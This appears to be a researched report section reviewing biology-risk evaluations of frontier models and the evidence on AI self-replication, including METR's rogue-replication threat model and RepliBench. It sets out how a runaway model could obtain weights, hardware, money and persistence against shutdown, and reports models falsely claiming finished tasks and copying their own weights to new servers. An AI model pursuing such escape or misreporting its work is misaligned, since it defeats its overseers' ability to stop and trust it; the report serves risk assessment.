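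## Written tests, trained scientists and the companies' own risk judgements

A laboratory trial takes many months, so most of the evidence about newer models comes from written tests, which a company can run quickly. AI companies also use these tests when they decide how tightly to restrict a model's help with biology. Those decisions are sound only if performance on questions about laboratory work is related to success in the laboratory.

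### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, to test practical knowledge that virologists learn on the job and seldom publish. The questions include images and deal largely with experiments that have gone wrong. In 2025 the test's makers reported that the best model at the time outscored 94% of expert virologists, even in the experts' own specialities. The experts' average score was 22%. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except an AI model or a colleague.

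Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the VCT, according to Anthropic's system card, the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Claude Mythos Preview had scored 57% in April 2026, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Anthropic has since changed how it runs the test, which moves scores by a few points, so the VCT can probably no longer distinguish between recent models.

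The experts' average is low partly because of how the test is marked. To get a question right, the test-taker has to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, with no partial credit. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time, with independent errors, gets 22% of the questions right, while someone who manages 90% gets 59%. The models do outperform the experts, but the gap in accuracy on a single statement is smaller than the gap in overall scores.

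In Collins's terms, the VCT measures relational tacit knowledge, because its writers could only use know-how they could put into words. The high scores are good evidence that models now have much of what journal articles leave out, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone can use that knowledge by hand. Each question also describes the problem clearly, whereas a beginner at a bench has to notice it first.

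### Beginners at a desk

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* measured how much of this knowledge beginners can get out of a model. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They worked on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had non-science backgrounds and alternated between working with AI and with only the internet. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and each worked under only one of these conditions.

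Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, an increase of about three and a half times. The study's headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63–6.87), is a ratio of odds. On the VCT, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

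They were much worse at knowing when they were right. When participants with AI said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for those without AI. Somebody acting on the answers given with AI in a laboratory would still be wrong more often than not.

AI made no clear difference on the long-form virology task, where the AI group averaged 53% and the internet group 58%. Everyone had received the published paper on which the task was based, and the researchers suspect that this made the task a test of reading rather than searching. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result less reliable. If their explanation is right, some of AI's advantage on the other tasks came from helping people find the right source, and that help matters less to anyone who already has the source.

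Active Site's trial used models of the same generation, but its best estimate of the gain in the laboratory was much smaller. The two studies had different participants and tasks, and the laboratory estimate was imprecise, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that written tests overstate how much AI helps a beginner do laboratory work.

### Tests built from real research

A question with a published answer is also a poor test of research, where the hard part is often deciding what to do next. Liu, Ho and colleagues, in *LifeSciBench*, say that most biology tests are narrow and reward recall. The test they built for OpenAI instead has 750 tasks written by experts. LabCritics, in its own *LifeSciBench*, reports pass rates of 36.1% for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-sciences model, and 25.7% for GPT-5.5. It also points out that OpenAI built the test, ran it and used it to promote its own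 model. Both models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) used a laboratory's own unpublished records to test AI agents. Their company, Gamow Labs, built 20 tasks from real projects in drug discovery and genomics. Each task gives an agent everything the scientists had on file when they made a decision. The agent has to commit to a next step, and graders compare its answer with the laboratory's decision using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. The novice study used a separate test with a similar name, the set of 2,457 questions announced in *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024).

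GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The five agents tested were better at saying what a measurement was, which they got right 47% of the time, than at choosing or ranking, where they met 21% of the criteria. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. In one task, four of the five designed the experiment that would have settled the question but ranked it second.

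Reilly and colleagues retested GPT-6 Astra on five decisions that every agent had got wrong, adding a one-sentence hint that pointed to evidence it already had. It got all five right. They conclude that the models have enough biological knowledge but don't reliably use it. That seems plausible, although whoever wrote the hints knew the answers, and a scientist in the middle of a project does not. The result also suggests that a trained user who knows where to look could get much more out of these models than a beginner.

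A score of 41% is hard to judge by itself. Gamow Labs reworked any task that a model solved too easily, which lowers the scores by design. The marking treats the laboratory's choice as correct, though other scientists might reasonably have chosen differently. The company also sells this kind of data to AI developers, so it benefits if the models look weak. But the gap between interpreting and choosing appeared within the same tasks, and these objections don't explain it.

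OpenAI has tried something similar with Bio-Probe, an exploratory test that Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. The model reads about an experiment and estimates how likely it is to support a given hypothesis. The test uses 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model cannot answer from memory, which is an advantage over older tests. But 21 results are very few, and predicting an outcome is only part of running a project.

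### What trained scientists gain

By Kremer's arithmetic, better plans help most where the manual skill already exists, so AI can help an expert more than a beginner even if it improves the expert's plans less. Suppose AI raises a beginner's chance of having a good plan from 0.2 to 0.8. If the beginner has a 0.1 chance of carrying it out in the lab, the overall chance of success rises by 6 percentage points. For a trained scientist with a 0.8 chance in the lab, raising the chance of a good plan from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 16 points. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a trial with beginners may miss the people AI helps most.

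The evidence on trained people comes almost entirely from planning exercises. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of ten among fifty PhD-level biologists and by 0.25 among fifty students. The larger gain among biologists fits the argument, though neither gain was statistically significant. In 2025 Anthropic reported that PhD-level biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 did 1.97 times as well on a virology planning task as those with only the internet.

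Anthropic ran another virology trial for the Mythos Preview card in April 2026. Mean scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for an agentic version of Mythos Preview, according to *Section 2*. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6.

These averages are a poor measure of danger, because a plan with four critical errors is as sure to fail as one with seven. The number of plans with no critical errors matters more. If the errors were scattered at random, about one plan in 74 would have none with Mythos Preview, compared with one in 735 with Opus 4.6, so a fall of about a third in the average could mean a tenfold rise in plans without critical errors. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors probably cluster in the weaker plans. A skilled scientist would also catch some of the errors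 along the way.

Anthropic ran a defensive exercise for Mythos 5.1 with the firm Frontier Design Group. Five teams, each pairing biologists with people experienced in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. No team worked without AI, so the exercise did not measure how much of the specialists' advantage the model removed.

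In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from a later exercise on two harmless topics. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. The teams had 16 hours, so the model seems to have made them seven or eight times as fast. The same calculation for Opus 5.5 gives about four times. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so although the teams produced plans much faster, the graders did not expect those plans to work.

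Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of trained scientists doing laboratory work with and without AI. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) comes closest. In it, GPT-5 suggested changes that made a molecular cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. The study tested the model's ideas in a working laboratory, but didn't compare how well scientists did with and without it. Such an improvement greatly helps a team that already gets the protocol to work, but does little for a beginner whose cloning fails altogether, as most beginners' did in Active Site's trial.

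### Five cases involving scientists

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Zimmermann (2026), in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*, quotes the company as saying that no other developer had published such evidence. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, three cases concerned modifying viruses and two concerned toxins. One group had ties to a military research institute, another scientist had state funding, and a third, working in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude, spent weeks on the project.

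In two of the five cases, users who already had the training and probably the laboratories wanted help applying for research funding. They were using the model to get money, a complementary asset, whereas discussions of AI and weapons usually assume that a model supplies knowledge and that the user has to find such assets elsewhere.

The cases are weak evidence that anyone was building a weapon. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Gounder that all the pathogens involved were existing public health threats and that armies have legitimate reasons to study disease. Some users had hidden their location or used dummy accounts. Koblentz said this might point to a secret programme, but it might equally mean that scientists in blocked countries wanted the best available tool. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state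 institutions and found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

It is also unclear how much the model helped, since these scientists could have done some of the work without it. When Claude refused to help the group with military ties, the group took its request to another company's model. Anthropic has not said whether that model answered. The absence of beginners from the five cases means little, because Anthropic could only report what it noticed. But the cases do confirm that trained people with institutions behind them want this kind of help, and no published laboratory trial has studied people like them.

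### Robots and hired laboratories

Someone without bench skills might instead pay for the work or have a machine do it. In Teece's terms, a contract laboratory is a generic asset. AI could make such laboratories easier to use by turning a vague request into exact instructions.

Parts of this already work. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a 2025 model, wrote scripts for a commercial liquid-handling robot that then assembled pieces of DNA correctly in three validation experiments. AutoDNA, the Shanghai laboratory run by AI agents, goes further, but its demonstrations did not involve living cells. Turner reports that in a newer evaluation, Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-6.2 Astra the longer task of modifying three harmless organisms and checking the results, all in simulation. A simulation is useful for testing whether a model can plan and run a sequence of steps, but less useful for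 finding out what happens when a batch of supplies is bad or a culture dies for no obvious reason, the problems that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's scientists described.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes produced plans that did not account for limits it had been given, such as a small laboratory or a shortage of staff. Together with the LabBench results, this suggests that a laboratory where robots do the manual work would still need somebody who can tell when a plan is unrealistic.

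Outsourcing also gives someone else the chance to refuse. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA, for example, screen orders for dangerous sequences. In Anthropic's test of whether a model could get around such screening, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one target out of ten. Anthropic intends to drop the test because it doubts that a passing design would work in reality, so the result is weak evidence either way. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early version of the model, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, rarely refused requests of this kind. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

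The protection therefore depends on suppliers and laboratory owners recognising a dangerous request. This barrier can be much stronger than tacit knowledge, because one refusal may stop a project that would otherwise have succeeded, but a company can also weaken it quickly by changing a policy.

### How companies set their thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI each distinguish between help for people with little training and help for experts who want to create something new.

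| Company and level | What a model at that level could do | Recent ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon with potential for catastrophe | Mythos 5.1 treated as having reached it, as a precaution |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of that kind | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 judged to be below it |
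| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol rated High |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, among other things | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol rated below it |

The definition of High comes from Fortune (2025), and the GPT-6.2 ratings come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) list separate sets of tests for High and Critical.

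Anthropic's definition of CB-2 includes a version of the bottleneck thesis, that scarce human expertise is currently the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic imagines a well-resourced team that, without the model, would have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. A model reaches CB-2 if it can do that specialist's job from design through to use.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also treats expertise as a major barrier, but she thinks it is held mainly by teams and organisations. On her account, most of the difficulty would remain even if a model could replace a brilliant individual, so crossing the CB-2 threshold would be less dangerous than the threshold implies.

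The threshold could also be too high. A small group that wanted to use a known agent would need competent advice and people able to notice mistakes, not a world-leading specialist. That case falls under CB-1, and Brent and McKelvey would say that models passed that threshold in 2024. The threshold definitions therefore cover the range of threats reasonably well, but a finding that a model is below CB-2 should reassure people only about new weapons.

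### From scores to decisions

Mythos 5.1 did well on most of the written tests for CB-1. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on Anthropic's two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers 0.80 notable. It also scored far above the experts' average on the VCT, but did poorly on the DNA screening test. From these results, Anthropic concludes only that the model "may cross the CB-1 threshold".

That caution is justified, because nobody has shown what any of these scores means for a person with a science degree and a laboratory. A model doesn't become dangerous at 0.80 on a written task, and Active Site's results show how poorly performance on paper can carry over to practice. OpenAI had the same difficulty in 2025, when it first applied its High rating, to ChatGPT Agent. It said it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice and was acting as a precaution. Sixteen months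 later, GPT-6.2 Astra has the same rating, even though models have improved a great deal. High now covers such a wide range that it reveals little about how much the risk has changed.

The decision on CB-2 depends less on scores. On one test, Mythos 5.1 had to predict how unfamiliar genetic sequences would behave and design better ones, and it matched the best of 57 people from the top of the American job market for this work. Anthropic did not treat that result as decisive and relied more on experts who tried to develop dangerous scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4, which would have meant insights like those of a world leader in the field.

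According to these experts, the model had few original ideas, kept returning to the same design and presented overly optimistic plans until someone challenged them. Some of its figures were guesses, and some were wrong by a factor of ten or more. People who knew how to question the model usually caught the errors, while others carried them forward. These weaknesses are good reasons to think that the model could not replace a leading specialist, and they also suggest that it would help a competent scientist considerably more than a beginner.

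A handful of ratings is weak evidence for such an important decision, particularly when three chemists disagree so widely. Anthropic also says that the experts mostly used a version of the model with its safeguards removed, which may have had worse judgement than the released one, and that this modestly lowers its confidence. The expert panels are still probably more relevant than the automated scores, because they assess a whole project rather than a single step.

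For the next model, Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz agrees that CB-2 was the wrong label but complains that Anthropic never says what result would have justified it. He also doubts that the method would detect a sudden jump before release. His complaint is fair, although it is hard to state such a result in advance when the evidence is mostly expert opinion. Comparisons over time are even harder because the definition has changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on an updated threshold for novel weapons. SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra, a useful outside check, found a highly capable model but no distinct jump in biological ability.

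Anthropic's view that the overall risk is low also depends more on its safeguards than on the models lacking ability. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. This makes sense for medicine, but the people likely to gain most from the model also get the least restricted version, so the system relies heavily on checking who applicants are.

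The safeguards have costs and gaps. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. It kept blocking requests in sensitive fields such as virology and toxicology. The same month, the Risk Report disclosed that Anthropic's biological weapons filters had not covered contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this lapse as the most serious item in the report. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public and better known to the company, so the lapse may have caused no harm, but a company that relies on filters needs to know where they are running.

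Treating a model as if it has reached CB-1 is sensible while the evidence is unclear, but it also removes much of the company's reason to find out whether the model really has. Anthropic says that it may spend less time on that question once the safeguards are in place, and that it may skip expensive work such as uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. Another laboratory trial might not affect a company's decision about whether to switch on its filters, but governments and researchers would learn a lot from it about how much people's lack of laboratory skill still protects the public, especially if the trial included trained scientists.

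## What a runaway model would need: METR's analysis and the RepliBench tests

Much of the delay in weapons programmes came from training people, because new designers needed years beside older colleagues. A model that copies itself avoids this delay. Its weights hold what it learned in training, so an exact copy starts with all the skill of the original. The copy only has to learn about the particular machine it runs on, and earlier copies can write that down. Anthropic tested this with small models that had to set up a working model on a device. When each copy left notes for the next, the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*.

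Tacit knowledge is therefore a much weaker barrier to self-replication than to weapon-building, but complementary assets could still be a strong one. A copied model needs hardware, money to pay for it and often an identity that suppliers will accept, and somebody or something has to keep all of this running.

### METR's threat model

METR published an analysis of "rogue replication" in November 2024. In this threat model, a model outside human control obtains its weights and computers to run them on, earns money to pay for more computers, keeps itself running and resists attempts to shut it down. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) had already defined "autonomous replication and adaptation", which includes the ability to turn money or other resources into more computing power. That definition left out escaping from a developer, because someone else might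 leak or steal the weights.

METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication. It estimated that agents with 5% of the market in one established kind of online fraud would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Customer checks might make data-centre chips harder to buy, but METR estimated that consumer graphics cards made up about 10% of the world's capacity for running models. After talking to specialists, it concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of their hardware.

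These estimates describe what very capable agents might achieve, and METR did not claim that any 2024 model could do so. The income estimate seems the least reliable because the 5% share is an assumption, and the agents would have to win that share from experienced criminals while banks and police responded.

Critics have raised two other objections. One is that agents become easier to find as they do more work, so a large population would be noticed and shut down. The other is that runaway agents would have far less computing power than the leading AI companies and would soon fall behind them. Both are good reasons to doubt that runaway models would rival those companies, but neither rules out a small population that lasts a long time. How dangerous that would be depends on the model. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that some models might spread widely but still be far from capable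 of large-scale harm, though it expects a dangerous one to be extraordinarily difficult to shut down.

METR's conclusion counts against the strong form of the bottleneck thesis but not the weak form, since an obstacle that isn't decisive can still delay a runaway model by months or expose it. The table lists what such a model would need and who might already have provided it.

| Need | Purpose | Who might already have provided it |
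|---|---|---|
| Weights | Running the model at all | The developer, if the model is open-weight |
| Hardware | Storing the weights and doing the calculations | Whoever deployed the model |
| Money | Rent, electricity and replacements | A person who launches the model with funds |
| Identity | Opening accounts with banks and cloud companies | A person or firm acting for the model |
| Upkeep | Fixing faults and recovering from shutdowns | A cloud company, for faults in the hardware |

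### Hardware

Nolan reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). At one byte each, 5 trillion parameters take up 5 terabytes. A common type of data-centre server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes, so just loading the model takes eight servers, or 64 chips. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, renting all 64 for a year costs about $1.1 million. Storing the parameters less precisely could halve the number of servers, usually with some loss of quality.

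*The Closing Window* calls frontier models relatively small and says a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster. This is compatible with the calculation above, since eight servers would be a modest order for a large business, even though they would be a very large expense for an agent with no bank account.

Smaller models need far less. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe Anthropic's experiments on cheap internet-connected devices. The team split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, or about $825 in total. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they ran it slowly. In another test, a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware it was given.

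But models small enough for such devices are not yet good enough at the rest of the job. Anthropic also built a simulated network of eight machines, put a self-copying agent on one and told it to spread to the others. Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman extrapolate from past progress and expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

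Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic had engineered the test to succeed. The researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no login. This is a good reason not to treat the test as a forecast for the open internet, where hardware has owners and at least some protection, but it doesn't affect the finding about the television boxes. If small models do catch up, a self-copying model would need only a collection of household gadgets instead of a row of servers, and far too many people own such gadgets for anyone to monitor them all.

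### Money and upkeep

A model that rents its hardware has to earn more than it costs to run. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes today's agents as "resource-dependent", because they run on computing power and tools that a human operator provides. If an agent could earn money and reliably use it to buy both, no single user could end its operation by withdrawing support. The paper's evidence that this is becoming realistic includes a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run), which Anthropic's agents wrote with little human guidance. The compiler shows that agents can do valuable work, but not that they can find customers, collect payment or spend it sensibly.

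Anthropic tested some of those skills in Project Vend, in which a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, but it lost money. Staff talked it into discounts, it sold some goods below cost, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money, although people could still talk them into bad decisions. These shops had a friendly landlord, a legal owner and people who stocked the shelves, so the experiment is weak evidence about an agent that would have to arrange all of that itself. The models have also improved a great deal since then.

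A runaway model would have to earn more than its running costs to spread. If each copy earns 10% more than it costs to run, and starting another costs as much as a month's running, a copy needs ten months to pay for the next one. If cloud companies and police shut down 10% of copies each month, the shutdowns cancel out the new copies and the population stays level. If they shut down 20%, the population halves about every seven months. Defenders would have to find every copy to end the population, but they can shrink it by finding enough of them each month.

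An agent on hijacked devices pays no rent, and Zhou and Freeman expect a population of such agents to double within days. If it doubled every four days, defenders would have to clear about 16% of the infected devices every day just to stop it growing. Zhou and Freeman call this growth slow, and it may be for malicious software, but it is much faster than a population could grow by saving up to rent hardware.

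### People who help

Somebody who launches a self-copying agent on purpose can supply its hardware, money and identity. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), which reports this year's best-known end-to-end replication experiment, notes that an agent acting on its own initiative faces additional barriers. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, similarly imagines about 100,000 runaway instances by November 2026, most of them launched by people who gave them starting money and told them to earn more. In the scenario, the size of the best models limits how many copies can run, and governments respond by requiring cloud companies to check customers' identities very thoroughly. Although the scenario isn't evidence, it is probably right that the first agents to spread would have human sponsors.

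An agent inside an AI company doesn't need a sponsor, because it is already running on the company's hardware. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about their internal use of agents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR judged that those agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected robustness to increase substantially in the following months. Such a deployment would not need money, an identity or a hardware supplier, but it would have to stay hidden from the company's staff. METR's judgment is therefore more worrying than it would be for an agent that had to obtain those assets outside the company.

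### What RepliBench measured

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure these abilities separately. AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a blog post from 2025, explains how the researchers broke replication down into the abilities it seemed to require, and then broke those down further until they had tasks they could test. They ended up with four areas:

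- **Obtaining weights:** the model has to copy a set of weights to another server, past security measures of varying strength.
- **Obtaining resources:** it has to get money or computing power, for example by opening an account with a cloud company or passing an identity check.
- **Replicating onto hardware:** it has to set up a working copy on another machine, and in one task the copy then has to do the same.
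- **Persistence:** it has to keep access to its machines and avoid coming back under human control.

The researchers ran the tests in a sealed environment and simulated outside services where they could. Cloud companies, payment processors, verification messages and the people whom models asked for money could all be simulated. This was necessary for safety, but a simulated bank has no fraud department to review its decisions later.

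The *RepliBench* paper, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, groups 86 tasks into 20 families, some with easier and harder variants, and reports tests of five models. (The blog post gives 65 tasks in one place, and seven models.) The main measure, pass@10, is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten tries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when only the hardest variants counted.

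Models did well where the interface was clear, such as when choosing a suitable machine on a cloud company's website or paying in cryptocurrency. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They could copy weights out past simple security but struggled with more realistic defences. They failed the identity check completely and could not reliably set up agents that would keep running. The institute concluded that models would face significant barriers in the ordinary financial system without "human enablers". It expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially, because better image generators had come out after the tests.

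Some failures may not have reflected a lack of ability. Some models reported finishing tasks on which they had done nothing, while others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, or skipped parts that seemed unethical. A model that refuses in a test might also refuse outside it, but anyone with the weights can retrain it to refuse less. The scores are therefore better evidence of what those models do as released than of what a determined person could get them to do.

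### One try and ten tries

A model can score 50% on pass@10 with a success rate of only about 7% per try if the tries are independent, since 1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. Whether ten tries is a fair allowance depends on what happens after a failure. An agent setting up software on a machine it already controls can fail nine times without anybody noticing, but it may not get a second chance if it fails to get past a company's security team.

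The table shows the overall chance of success for a hypothetical model that succeeds on 7% of tries and can make up to ten, if each failure might lead someone to notice and stop it.

| Chance that a failure ends the attempt | Chance of success within ten tries |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 100% | 7% |

A score that allows ten tries is about right for installing a copy on hardware that nobody is watching. It is too generous for stealing weights from a company that monitors its servers, or for passing any check where a failure leads the supplier to close the account. But many copies working at once could make more than ten tries between them, as long as one copy's failure did not expose the others.

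### From parts to the whole

The institute argued that if RepliBench's breakdown of replication is right and models cannot do all the tasks, they probably can't replicate by themselves. It did not claim that a model able to do every task could also carry out a full replication.

Doing the whole job is harder than doing each step separately, because the chances of success at each step multiply and because one step can make the next one harder. A theft of weights that succeeds but sets off an alarm leaves the model with less time to find hardware. A careless payment may get an account closed a week later. Separate tests miss these effects because they start each task from a clean position. Anthropic's small models showed the difference in practice, as they could manage many of the steps but not the whole sequence.

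A failed step also implies safety only if there is no way around it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trouble with well-defended weights would not matter for an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Its failure on the identity check would not matter if a person had opened the account. Each additional alternative raises the chance of success, whereas each additional required step lowers it. If a model has three independent ways to get hardware and each has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Testing only one of them would make the model look unlikely to succeed.

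A runaway model can get weights, money or an account from somebody else, but it needs persistence, the ability to keep itself running, whenever people are trying to stop it. Models' weak persistence results in 2025 were therefore more reassuring than their failure to pass identity checks, which received more attention.

### Newer figures

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave later RepliBench results in December 2025. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two frontier models had passed 60%. These appear to be ordinary success rates, which are stricter than pass@10, so they can't be compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result. The models were still better at the early stages of obtaining money and computing power than at setting up copies and keeping access. The institute thought they were unlikely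 to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. It had no evidence at the time of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reached a similar judgement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They wrote that models could not reliably complete key steps such as identity verification and had shown persistence only in certain laboratory settings. In at least one such setting, a model given the opportunity copied what it had been told were its own weights to new servers. Some of the report was already out of date, since its chart of replication abilities showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both at least about a year old.

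It also judged that models could not yet operate autonomously for long, which used to be one of the better reasons for confidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cited METR's estimate that replication would require the ability to complete tasks lasting weeks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had even odds of completing a software task that takes a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Within a year, METR (2026) reported that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, which would take a person weeks.

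Recreating a program suits an agent unusually well because the goal is clear and the agent can check its own work. METR found agents significantly weaker at problems that required strategic judgement, stealth and an understanding of what an adversary would do, which are the skills a runaway model needs to persist. The length of tasks an agent can finish is no longer much of a barrier, but by June 2026 agents still seemed to have trouble hiding from people who were looking for them.

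No RepliBench scores from after summer 2025 seem to be public. Agents have improved so much since then that the published scores probably greatly understate their current abilities. The weak results on persistence may also be out of date, although METR's findings suggest that agents have improved more slowly at persistence than at ordinary programming.

### Agents that copy only their instructions

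An agent can spread by copying much less than the weights, application code and software environment that *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts as a complete replica. Most agents are fairly small programs that hold instructions, notes and tools and send requests to a model on someone else's servers. A copy can run on an ordinary computer without the weights or expensive chips, as long as it has access to a model and a way to pay for it.

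This removes the two largest costs of replication but makes the copies depend on a supplier. The developer remains in control by Leike's rule of thumb, because the model still runs on its servers. The developer can read the requests and close the account, which stops every copy that used it. As long as only a few companies offer models good enough for the job, they are in a strong position to intervene.

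That position weakens as open-weight models improve. The institute's trends report put them between four and eight months behind the best closed models at the end of 2025. Any company with suitable hardware can offer an open-weight model, so an agent that loses one supplier could move to another, and some suppliers will be less careful than others. Even a careful supplier may miss an agent that nobody is responsible for, because it may send much the same requests as an agent doing its owner's accounts.

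A model that copies only its instructions is therefore limited mostly by how vigilant other people are. RepliBench's results on money and persistence still apply to this case, but its results on stealing weights and setting up models hardly do. Such an agent would be easier to start than one with its own weights and hardware and, for now, easier to stop.

### Why companies dropped replication as a threshold

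AI companies once treated replication as one of the main dangers to test for before a release. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that past versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the companies' safety rules, listed it as an ability that required safeguards. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI placed replication in a research category for abilities that might cause severe harm but did not yet meet the company's criteria for formal thresholds. The website Live in the Future reports that Anthropic removed replication from version 3.0 of its policy in early 2026, and that neither company now has a safety rule that replication would trigger.

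There is a reasonable case for the change. A decent software engineer can rent a server and pay for it, and that ability is not dangerous in itself. The serious harms people fear from a runaway model would come from other abilities, such as expert hacking or automated AI research, and companies can set thresholds for those directly. Replication was partly a stand-in for general competence when models had little of it, and it is less useful for that now that models can do most of the component tasks.

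The case against dropping the replication threshold is that replication makes mistakes harder to reverse. A company can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous if every copy runs on its own servers, but not if copies are running in places it doesn't know about. The 2023 definition of replication was useful for the same reason, since a model that could not survive by itself could do only limited harm if it was leaked or stolen, whatever its other abilities. This argument does not depend on replication being harmful in itself. A threshold for hacking ability only partly replaces one for replication, because a model with human sponsors may need very little hacking to spread. Without a replication threshold, a company can still run the tests, but it is no longer committed to any particular response if the results are bad.

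## The 2026 experiment in which models copied themselves from machine to machine

RepliBench scored the parts of replication separately. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that investigates dangerous abilities in AI systems, tested two of them together. In each trial, an agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and set up a working copy of a model there without human help. A trial succeeded if the new copy answered requests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports the results of more than 1,000 trials.

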